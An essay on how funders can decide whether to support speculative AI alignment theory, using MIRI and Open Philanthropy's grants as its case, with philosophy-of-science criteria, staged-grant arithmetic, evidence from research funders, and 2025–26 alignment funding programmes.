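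Judging approaches by how fast they solve problems helps new ones. An old approach that has solved fifty problems in fifty years may deserve more belief than a new one that has solved three in two years, but the new one is solving them faster. A funder could therefore think HRAD is probably wrong and still have a good reason to support it, which is close to the position Open Philanthropy took in 2017. To make this comparison, the funder would need a dated list of solved problems for HRAD and for competing research.

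Such a list would be hard to agree on. Laudan acknowledged to critics in *The Philosophy of Progress* (1981) that his approach still needed clear criteria for counting problems and weighing their importance. Soares considered two of the five MIRI results in the 2016 review to be halves of one, which would reduce the count to four. A programme that sets its own problems can also solve them at a higher rate by choosing easier ones. The rule is even harder to apply to deconfusion, because that work consists largely of finding out what the problem is.

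Von Eckardt also criticises Laudan's suggestion, with particular attention to cognitive science. As she states it, the suggestion gives a reason to back the tradition that is progressing fastest, but no reason to reject the others. A funder with enough money for several projects still has to decide whether to fund the second fastest.

Another of Laudan's arguments is at least as relevant to MIRI. He denied that science can sensibly aim at true theories, because he thought it irrational to adopt a goal if people don't know how to achieve it, can't tell whether they are getting closer to it, and wouldn't recognise success. Trying to lower the risk from advanced AI through a theory of ideal agents comes close to fitting this description. Laudan proposed that science aim to solve problems instead, because people can recognise when a problem is solved. A funder can adopt the same aim, but solved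 problems matter to it only if they also make AI safer.

### Worth pursuing for whom, and for what purpose

Philosophers have proposed many other tests of pursuit-worthiness, meaning whether an idea deserves further work, as distinct from belief. Duerr and Fischer list the main ones in *Rationally warranted promise*, and these include fertility, conceptual viability and potential coherence. They then ask on what basis to judge these criteria, which philosophers have not settled.

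Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer argue in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* that people often talk past each other about whether it is rational to pursue a project because they leave out part of the claim. On their account, it is rational for someone to pursue a project if and only if doing so serves a particular set of goals, so a complete claim has to identify the project, the person or group pursuing it, and the goals.

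This clears up much of the disagreement about agent foundations. Logical induction is a respectable achievement if the goal is to understand reasoning, even if no engineer ever uses it, but the theorem needs much more support if the goal is to make AI systems safer within twenty years. Šešelja and colleagues call the first kind of value epistemic and the second practical. They hold that a responsible case for practical value requires epistemic value and something more. The favourable review of 2017 was strong evidence of epistemic value, but Open Philanthropy was paying mainly for practical value.

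They also distinguish between judging that a scientific community would benefit if someone pursued a theory and deciding to pursue it oneself. A field with several theories in development is more robust, because its dominant theory may turn out to be wrong. In the 1910s and 1920s, many geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift and thought it didn't deserve further work. Those geologists could have rejected the theory and still been glad that someone was working on it.

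This is a good argument for having some agent foundations research, and Dewey made a version of it, but it doesn't determine how much one foundation should pay. Šešelja and colleagues point out that a funder may also need to judge projects together. If the theory it ranks highest would use up the whole budget, two slightly weaker ones may be the better choice. By 2020 Open Philanthropy was covering more than half of MIRI's budget, so it needed to show that this much theory was worth more than what else the money could buy.

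Philosophers decide whether an idea is worth developing mainly by looking at its prospects. Šešelja and Straßer (2014), in *Epistemic justification in the context of pursuit*, propose four criteria: consistency, dense logical connections between the idea's parts, explanatory power, and a programmatic character, meaning it offers a way to continue the work. MIRI's papers do fairly well on consistency and having a next step. Their explanatory power is more doubtful, since Dewey found no working AI system that such a theory helped to explain.

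Šešelja and colleagues also discuss the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. They say that justifying it requires a method that guides the search, some likelihood of success, and benefits that outweigh the dangers. Astronomers who have found nothing can at least report which stars they have checked. Researchers in agent foundations have no comparable list, because nobody knows how many concepts a finished theory would need.

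This account is too flexible. Almost any project serves some goal, so supporters can justify a disappointing grant by choosing its goal afterwards. A funder can prevent this only by writing down the goal before making the grant.

### What Turing and Shannon had to show early on

The best argument against demanding early evidence comes from basic science. In 1936, to settle a question in logic, Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Nobody had yet built a general-purpose electronic computer. In 1948 Claude Shannon published a mathematical theory of communication that mobile phones and data storage now depend on. Neither man could have given a funder a credible account of how his work would later be used. Dewey and Soares both cited Turing as a precedent for HRAD, and Soares also cited Shannon.

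Defenders of basic research can also argue that a funder that insists on a visible path to use will favour projects close to existing technology, which companies and governments already support. It will miss the neglected ideas that hits-based giving is meant to find. It may even distort the research it does fund, since people who have to show results in two years will choose questions they can answer in that time.

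This is a strong case against asking researchers to predict the final payoff, but the early evidence for Turing's and Shannon's work didn't depend on that payoff.

Turing solved a problem that David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had posed in 1928. They had asked for a mechanical procedure that would determine whether any given statement in a basic system of logic is valid. In 1936 Turing proved that no such procedure exists. Alonzo Church reached the same answer that year by a different method, and Turing showed that their two definitions of computation were equivalent. A funder in 1937 couldn't have foreseen modern computing, but it could have asked logicians whether Turing had answered the question.

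Shannon's theory gave engineers a limit they could immediately compare with their existing methods. If a line carries ones and zeros and flips 11% of them at random, no method can reliably send more than about half a bit of message for each bit transmitted, but there are methods that come arbitrarily close to that limit. Marcel Golay and Richard Hamming had published important error-correcting codes by 1950, although practical codes that came very close to the limit took until the 1990s.

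Some important work had no early uptake. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. A funder that looked only at uptake would have dropped him. But anyone with a garden could have checked his results by repeating his crosses.

Funders should therefore treat early uptake as evidence, but not as a requirement. Suppose 60% of theories that eventually prove fundamental attract outside users within five years, compared with 10% of other theories. A funder that initially gave a theory a 10% chance of being fundamental should raise that estimate to 40% if outsiders use it within that time and lower it to about 5% if they don't. Even at 5%, a cheap project might still deserve support if its potential benefits were enormous.

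Logical induction looks fairly good by these standards as a contribution to the theory of reasoning. Philosophers had been discussing how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements since at least the 1960s, so MIRI answered an existing question, and anyone could check the paper. Its contribution to AI engineering was much weaker, since machine learning researchers still weren't using it in 2018.

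### Five questions for a theory project

A funder can turn these ideas into questions that don't require it to predict a discovery.

1. **Is there a stated path from result to use?** The applicants don't need to know every step, but they should describe the path well enough for a critic to say which step is missing.
2. **Would some result within a few years lower the estimate?** This is Popper's demand, applied to the funding case and limited to the funder's horizon.
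3. **Do negative reviews count?** If praise would raise the funder's estimate, the absence of praise has to lower it, at least slightly.
4. **Can outsiders inspect the work?** Lakatos allowed people to persist with a failing programme only if they were honest about its public record, and a record that nobody can read can't keep them honest.
5. **Do supporters save the case after each failure by changing its grounds?** New grounds are acceptable if they bring a new test, as FitzGerald's did.

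A hypothetical proposal shows what good answers could look like. AI developers sometimes use one model to check another model's work, but this helps little if both make the same mistakes. Two mathematicians want to develop a theory that predicts, from measurable features of two models, how often both will miss the same error. Developers could use it to choose better checkers. Within eighteen months, the mathematicians will test the theory on twenty pairs of public models, and it has to predict these shared misses better than a simple rule based on how similar the models' training data is.

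Suppose the funder thinks there is a 30% chance that the theory is sound, and that a sound theory would pass the test 80% of the time and an unsound one 20%. A pass should raise the funder's estimate to about 63%, and a failure should lower it to about 10%. In the earlier example based on Dewey's estimate, complete failure on today's systems lowered the figure only from 25% to 21%.

| Question | Agent foundations in 2016 | Directions begun in 2017 | Invented proposal |
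|---|---|---|---|
| Stated path from result to use? | In outline, with most steps missing | In outline, with the details private | Yes, from prediction to choice of checker |
| Could a result within a few years lower the estimate? | Slightly | Yes for MIRI's leaders, but no public test | Yes, the test on twenty pairs |
| Do negative reviews count? | Very little for MIRI, more for the funder | No public reviews | Yes, any reviewer can check the proofs and the test |
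| Can outsiders inspect the work? | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Do supporters change the grounds after failure? | Disputed | No, MIRI announced the failure | No, a revised theory would need a new test |

The 2017 directions did worst on openness, yet MIRI's leaders said in 2020 that the work had largely failed. So a private project can be falsifiable to the people inside it, but here the funder and the public had to rely on the leaders' candour.

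### Where the answers are disputed

MIRI's defenders would probably object to the first answer for agent foundations, because they expect basic understanding to help in many ways nobody can list beforehand. The point is fair, and Shannon's theory did help with many problems. But if Dewey and his colleagues couldn't fill in the missing steps after so many hours, a funder should at least lower its estimate.

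The second answer can be challenged from the other side, because the funding case was more falsifiable than it looked. The rapid progress of deep learning weakened it, as Open Philanthropy's advisers had said it would. But that progress came from other laboratories, and the theorists' own results played little part. Open Philanthropy could have watched for that progress and reduced its support accordingly, though it never published such a condition.

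MIRI and its funder, Open Philanthropy, have to be judged separately on how they treated negative reviews. MIRI predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, so their criticism carried little weight. Open Philanthropy did give the reviews weight, since its doubts about the research were the main reason it rejected a larger grant.

The last question is the hardest to answer, because Open Philanthropy had several reasons for the 2016 grant besides the research. A defender can say that the grounds for funding a project with several benefits don't change when one benefit falls short. A critic can reply that the conditions for renewal allowed such a change, because a new benefit of another kind could replace progress in the research. Both are right about the 2016 document. It would be possible to tell whether the grounds had changed only if Open Philanthropy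 had said how much of the grant depended on each reason, so that it could reduce the amount when a reason failed.

### What a project that fails the questions may still be worth

These questions show whether a funder can learn from a project, not whether the project will succeed. Someone could give poor answers to all five and still be right. But the funder couldn't distinguish that person from the many others who give the same answers and are wrong, so its estimate of the project's chances should stay close to the success rate of such projects in general.

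If no result can change its estimate of the project's promise, the funder will know no more when it considers a renewal in the tenth year than it did in the first. Ten annual grants of $1 million are then one decision to spend $10 million, and the funder should ask at the beginning whether the project is worth that much. The option to stop, which made an early experiment valuable in Kerr and colleagues' example, has no value here.

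A project may also deserve funding for reasons other than its theory, such as training researchers who move on to other work or introducing a concept that others in the field adopt. A funder can check for both within a few years, but should then compare the project with programmes that pursue those benefits directly.

Other people may have good reasons to continue. A foundation for philosophy or mathematics could support logical induction because it helps us understand reasoning, without asking whether it will make AI safer. Researchers can spend their own time on an idea nobody else believes in, which Lakatos considered rational as long as they were honest about the odds.

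## Grant designs that let a funder learn from a long shot

A funder that can't predict whether a theory will help can still choose between committing all the money at the start and paying for part of the work while keeping the option to stop. That option is valuable only if the funder will know more when it decides whether to continue.

### Paying in stages

Suppose a research project costs $5 million, has a 5% chance of success, and would be worth $100 million to the funder if it succeeded. Its expected value is $5 million, so a funder that pays for everything at once breaks even on average. Now suppose the funder pays $1 million first, and the other $4 million only after a favourable signal, such as a passed test or a good review. The project needs both payments to succeed.

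A signal that is always right is favourable 5% of the time. The funder then spends $1.2 million on average, still gets every success, and comes out $3.8 million ahead. Real signals are less accurate. In the table, 80% accuracy means that the signal is favourable for 80% of the projects that would succeed and unfavourable for 80% of those that would fail.

| Accuracy of the signal | Chance of a favourable signal | Chance of success after a favourable signal | Average spending | Average benefit | Average gain |
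|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 100% | $1.20m | $5.00m | $3.80m |
| 80% | 23% | 17% | $1.92m | $4.00m | $2.08m |
| 60% | 41% | 7% | $2.64m | $3.00m | $0.36m |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | $3.00m | $2.50m | −$0.50m |

At 50% accuracy, the signal is no better than a coin toss. A funder that follows it loses money, because half the time it spends the first $1 million and then abandons a project that is no worse than at the start. It would do better to ignore the signal and always pay the remaining $4 million, but that is the same as paying $5 million at once, so staging gains nothing.

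The gain is also zero at 55% accuracy. An unfavourable signal then lowers the chance of success only to 4.1%, and a 4.1% chance of $100 million is still worth more than the $4 million left to pay. A signal this weak has no value to this funder, because even an unfavourable one wouldn't make it stop funding the work.

Very large stakes cause the same problem. If success were worth $1 billion, an unfavourable signal with 80% accuracy would leave a 1.3% chance of success, worth $13 million, and the funder would again keep paying. A funder that believes a theory might prevent human extinction can justify continuing to fund it after almost any bad news.

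A funder deciding whether to continue a long shot after bad news can compare it with other long shots instead of with its cost. A new project with a 5% chance of success for $5 million offers one percentage point per million dollars. The old project now offers about a third of a point. If success would be equally valuable in both, the funder should move the money, however large that value is. This assumes that other projects are available, which was harder to count on in 2016, when few people worked on AI risk.

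### The Howard Hughes and ARPA-E studies

The table also assumes that researchers do the same work under either arrangement. But people whose funding depends on an early result may choose a project that is sure to produce one. The economist Gustavo Manso modelled this problem and found that the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. A funder may even do better by promising to continue after poor early results, even though stopping at that point would save money. That promise gives up the option to stop, which is what makes funding in stages valuable.

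To test the model, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two groups of American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large research charity, had appointed the 73 investigators in one group between 1993 and 1995. The institute appoints people for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction freely. The first review mainly checks whether they have taken on new and uncertain projects, and the second depends much more on results. Investigators who lose their appointment get two more years of funding while they look for other support.

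The comparison group held grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. A typical NIH grant runs for three to five years, pays for a specific project with defined deliverables, and is hard to renew after a failure. Hughes investigators are already distinguished when appointed, so the economists chose NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes, and weighted that group to resemble the Hughes group.

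The economists estimated that a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and output of papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%. Hughes investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than any they had written before their appointment. They took up newer topics, and a wider range of journals cited their work. One would expect people taking bigger risks to have both more hits and more flops.

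However, the institute did not choose its investigators at random, and an appointment brings money, prestige and talented students as well as time. The economists could only partly separate these effects from the effect of the incentives. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished".

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its programme directors set technical milestones and can end, shrink or expand a project while it is running. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses the agency's internal data to examine how they do this. The directors changed projects often, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong. Projects whose time or budget was cut were less likely to produce short-term outputs than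 projects that ended up close to their original size.

This pattern suggests that the directors could recognise weak projects, though the cuts may also have disrupted the work. The study can't show how much the portfolio gained, because it describes a single agency that manages its projects this way. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) likewise describes active management as important but no guarantee of success.

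Formal evaluations measure outputs such as patents and papers, which arrive much sooner than breakthroughs. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) point out that nobody can measure how often a programme produces a one-in-a-thousand idea before politicians have to decide whether to keep the programme. They also describe how DARPA, the military agency on which ARPA-E is modelled, changed after Tony Tether became director in 2001. Tether made more use of milestones and ended projects that missed them. The share of DARPA's money going to academic researchers fell by half while the agency's total funding stayed constant. He was also steering the agency towards military applications, so the milestones may explain only part of the fall.

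A funder of alignment theory who followed the Hughes results would leave a theorist alone for several years, while one who followed ARPA-E's practice would check often and cut funding quickly. Each model also depends on a kind of evidence that theorists rarely produce. An energy researcher can measure whether a battery stores more charge than it did last year, but a theorist on the same schedule could meet every milestone by promising theorems that are already nearly finished. Hughes investigators published an average of 29 papers in their first five years, and the institute could ask eminent biologists to judge the best five. Open Philanthropy had trouble finding even two outside reviewers for each of MIRI's papers.

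A funder of theory can still borrow from the Hughes institute, which gives people freedom for a fixed term and then judges them. The funder could promise five years of support, check midway only whether the researchers are trying new approaches, and make the second term depend on a strict outside review. The institute keeps its own investigators off the review panel. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a good deal of freedom, but made its 2019 and 2020 grants without a new published review.

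Funding like the two years of support that follow a Hughes appointment could also be useful for theory projects. If a funder promises at the start that it would reduce funding gradually, stopping does less damage to an organisation that depends on its money, and the grantee has more reason to believe the funder could stop.

### Conditions, forecasts and reviews

A staged grant needs a written stopping condition for deciding whether to continue funding. It should name a result, a date, a judge other than the grantee, and what will happen to the money. Open Philanthropy's 2016 renewal conditions had an approximate date but no named judge. A stricter condition for agent foundations might have required that, within three years, two research groups with no ties to MIRI use one of its definitions to establish something about a machine learning system. Three named computer scientists would decide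 whether this had happened, and if it hadn't, support would fall by half each year.

A condition for ending support would stop a funder that keeps finding new reasons to continue. It would also have ended support for Mendel, whose work biologists ignored for decades. A funder can reduce the risk of dropping work like his by allowing itself to override the condition, provided it publishes its reasons. A published override is easier to criticise than a routine renewal.

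Conditions are more useful if they also show why a project failed. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, written for Issues in Science and Technology by the temporary first head of ARPA-H, the US health research agency, argues that to learn what makes such agencies succeed, we have to understand when and why they don't. Soares couldn't tell whether the failure MIRI announced in 2020 was caused by poor execution, a hard problem or a flawed theory. A grant for that work could have included separate tests of execution and theory, such as whether the software ran by a certain date and whether an engineer who hadn't written it could predict its behaviour.

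A funder learns little about its hit rate from a run of failed grants, but it can learn from forecasting interim results, even those that don't determine whether a project succeeds. Suppose it forecasts 20 independent events, such as a completed proof or an outside group adopting a method, and gives each a 30% chance. If the forecasts are sound, the probability that two or fewer happen is less than 4%, so an overconfident funder could discover its error within a couple of years.

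The grantee should record a forecast too. Suppose the grantee gives an event a 60% chance and the funder gives it 20%. If the event happens, the evidence favours the grantee's view by three to one, and if it doesn't, it favours the funder's view by two to one. Over many events, the funder would learn how far to defer to the grantee's optimism. Dewey had to guess this when he arrived at his 10%. But accurate forecasts about papers don't show that anyone can forecast whether the papers will make AI safer. A grantee can also make its forecasts look accurate by proposing events it largely controls.

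A funder learns the most from reviews if it settles the procedure before it knows the verdicts. It can decide how many reviewers to consult, state that number, and write into the contract that the reviews will be published anonymously. Readers can then judge how much weight to give one enthusiastic review. Publishing the reviewers' reasons won't reveal an error they all share, so at least one reviewer should come from a field with different assumptions.

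Ordinary reviewers have little incentive to spend weeks looking for a flaw. A funder could pay a critic to do so, for example $50,000 for three months of work, which is 1% of a $5 million grant. The critic might look for a simple case in which a proposed definition gives an absurd answer, or for a missing step between the theory and its intended use. A paid critic will object to something in any proposal, so the funder would learn little from the number of objections. It would need a third person to decide which ones the applicants had answered. Even a skilled critic can't find a flaw that depends on facts nobody yet knows, such as what AI systems will look like in 2040.

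Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language, can now do part of a mathematical review without a person. One of MIRI's 2016 papers used one. A machine-checked proof of the result on delayed feedback would have settled whether the gaps one reviewer found were serious. It wouldn't have answered the reviewers' larger complaint that the result mattered little, because a proof assistant checks whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, not whether the assumptions suit the problem.

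### Prizes and separate funders

A funder who offers a prize doesn't pay for failures, but someone else has to. In the earlier example, a team would have to risk $5 million for a 5% chance of winning, so the prize would have to be $100 million for the team to break even on average. Prizes are more practical for small problems. If a problem takes $20,000 of work and a capable researcher has an even chance of solving it, a $40,000 prize would be enough to break even on average. The funder also has to state the problem precisely enough to recognise a solution. Deconfusion is meant to produce such a statement, so a prize can't easily fund deconfusion itself, though it could fund the work that follows.

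With several funders, a good project that one overlooks may still be funded by another. If each of five funders would independently back 30% of good projects and 10% of poor ones, about 83% of good projects and 41% of poor ones would find at least one backer.

| Rule | Good projects funded | Poor projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| One funder decides | 30% | 10% |
| Any one of five is enough | 83% | 41% |
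| At least two of five must agree | 47% | 8% |

If any one of the five funders can fund a project alone, good projects rarely go without money, but poor ones often get it too. If two must agree, the group funds more of the good projects and fewer of the poor ones than a single funder would. Requiring two to agree is therefore useful when deciding whether to expand a project that one enthusiast has already given a small first grant.

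The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses a version of the permissive rule. Several recommenders study the applications separately, and each states how valuable additional money would be to each applicant. A program turns their answers into a proposed allocation, and the donors make the final decision. The fund designed this process to favour an applicant that one recommender is excited about over one that everybody mildly likes.

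The arithmetic works only if the judges form their opinions independently. One of the fund's recommenders told an applicant for a policy grant that they had relied mostly on what people in Washington said. If several recommenders ask the same people, or one foundation treats another's grant as an endorsement, the opinions are no longer independent.

### How alignment funders chose projects in 2025 and 2026

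Coefficient Giving, still called Open Philanthropy at the time, invited proposals for technical AI safety research in early 2025. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, according to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025). By comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put the funder's grants for technical alignment and oversight at around $12 million for the whole of the previous year. (Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is also its own main funder.)

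Applicants began with a 300-word summary and could expect an answer within two weeks. If the funder was interested, it asked for research plans, a timeline and a budget, and aimed to decide within about two months. It planned to make most grants between $50,000 and $5 million. A short video call would usually be enough for small grants, while larger grants required a discussion of the funder's biggest doubts.

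The funder listed 21 research areas, starred its favourites, and marked three for which it would set a high bar. Two of the three were conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. A proposal like MIRI's in 2016 would probably have belonged in one of these two. The funder still wanted theory, including a starred area on estimating how often a model will misbehave in ways too rare to find by sampling, and an unstarred area on the mathematics of why models generalise well or badly. Both areas concern existing neural networks, so researchers can test their results on those networks.

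Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list favoured areas its evaluators already knew. This makes the reviews more reliable but works against one aim of hits-based giving, finding important ideas that nobody at the foundation yet understands. The high bar is a reasonable compromise if proposals sometimes clear it. The staff also look for projects themselves. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes work that includes interviewing outside experts and persuading researchers to take up neglected problems.

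The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from public, corporate and philanthropic funders. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the project's priorities from the most theoretical to the most empirical, beginning with information theory, cryptography and computational complexity.

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required proposals to be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, with an adequate team and budget. An actionable proposal needed tangible outputs and a path for others to use them. Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor, and a panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the proposals. Each funder in the group could also score applications by its own criteria.

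The AI Security Institute reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that it received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Total funding had by then grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

In one funded project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are combining theory with an early test. They are studying a training method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce. They will test the method at a meaningful scale and examine whether this predictability lets them steer training towards safer solutions. Another project, by the economists Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues, applies the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI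 systems, including what such systems should remember or forget. Its usefulness will depend more than the first project's on what developers and policymakers do with the results.

The AI Security Institute pays grants monthly in arrears, once the researchers have submitted milestone reports. In exceptional cases, it may pay one instalment in advance. At the end, the researchers submit a final report, and the project's staff check whether they achieved all the agreed outcomes. The institute's *Grants* page lists similar payment terms for its Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for a broader range of AI security research.

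These rules give the funder a chance to stop every month, but a monthly report on a theory may show little except that people are working on it, which is a signal of about 50% accuracy in the earlier table. The final check is also weak, because if a team discovers halfway through that its original question was confused, achieving the agreed outcomes may be the wrong thing to do. A funder that wants to learn from theory should be willing to change the milestones and record why it did so.

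A staged grant also needs a funder for the next stage. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round, which the AI Security Institute expected to open that summer. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* page said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though other academic grants would follow. Researchers with promising first results may therefore have to persuade a different funder that hasn't followed their work.

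Other funders also offer money. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that backs the Alignment Project, invited proposals until May 2026 for work on understanding and controlling risks from advanced AI. Its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another, for projects lasting one to three years. Coefficient Giving announced in 2026 that it was urgently scaling up its work on AI and had been changing its methods to act faster, because transformative AI may arrive soon. That possibility also counts against copying the Hughes institute's five-year terms. A theory that needs ten years to mature may come too late, but a funder in a hurry is also more likely to skip the outside review.

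### The dispute over formal criteria

The Alignment Project publishes its criteria and uses an independent panel, as is standard among public funders. In June 2025 the head of an AI policy group argued that private funders in the field neglect these practices. His group had closed for lack of money after the main AI safety funders turned it down. He checked the backgrounds of AI safety grantmakers at five private funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and found nobody who had been a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. He wanted funders to publish scoring rules, assign points to each criterion, and tell applicants how they had done.

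His experience came from scoring programmes for homeless people, where an application earned points for providing the promised number of apartments or enrolling clients in health insurance. He argued that written scores keep staff from favouring whatever they find interesting, and that applicants can't plan without knowing the standard. He also thought AI safety grantmakers can't learn from experience as malaria funders can, because the outcome they care about may come only once and too late.

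He had an obvious stake in the matter, and he was writing about policy work rather than mathematics. But his complaint resembles Dunja's about MIRI's 2017 grant, and he had years of practice in the methods he recommended.

One grantmaker replied that applicants would chase any published target, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Another had hoped to compare projects by how much each reduced the risk of catastrophe, but concluded that such estimates were too hard and that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since closed, said that the fund deliberately employed people with different principles. Its managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average passed a threshold, but they had no shared rules for assigning scores.

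The critic answered that a funder can score the quality of meetings as well as their number, and can overrule a score if it writes down why. This is a good answer for policy work but only partly convincing for alignment theory. Counting theorems doesn't measure safety the way counting apartments measures what a housing programme is meant to provide, and nobody has the information a better scoring rule would need.

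A grant's design can preserve the information a funder does have. If Open Philanthropy had scored MIRI in 2016 for technical quality, relevance to real AI systems and benefits to the field, and had published new scores with each renewal, readers could have seen which scores rose enough to justify the larger grants. The scores would still have been opinions, but a later reviewer could have checked them against what happened.

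Scoring tends to favour proposals without obvious weaknesses. Suppose a panel gives up to 10 points on each of five criteria. A sensible proposal that earns 6 on each gets 30 points. A strange one that earns 10 for originality and 10 for importance, but 3 on each of the others, gets 29 and loses. A funder looking for hits could let each panel member choose one proposal a year to fund regardless of its total, provided the member publishes a signed explanation and records a forecast.
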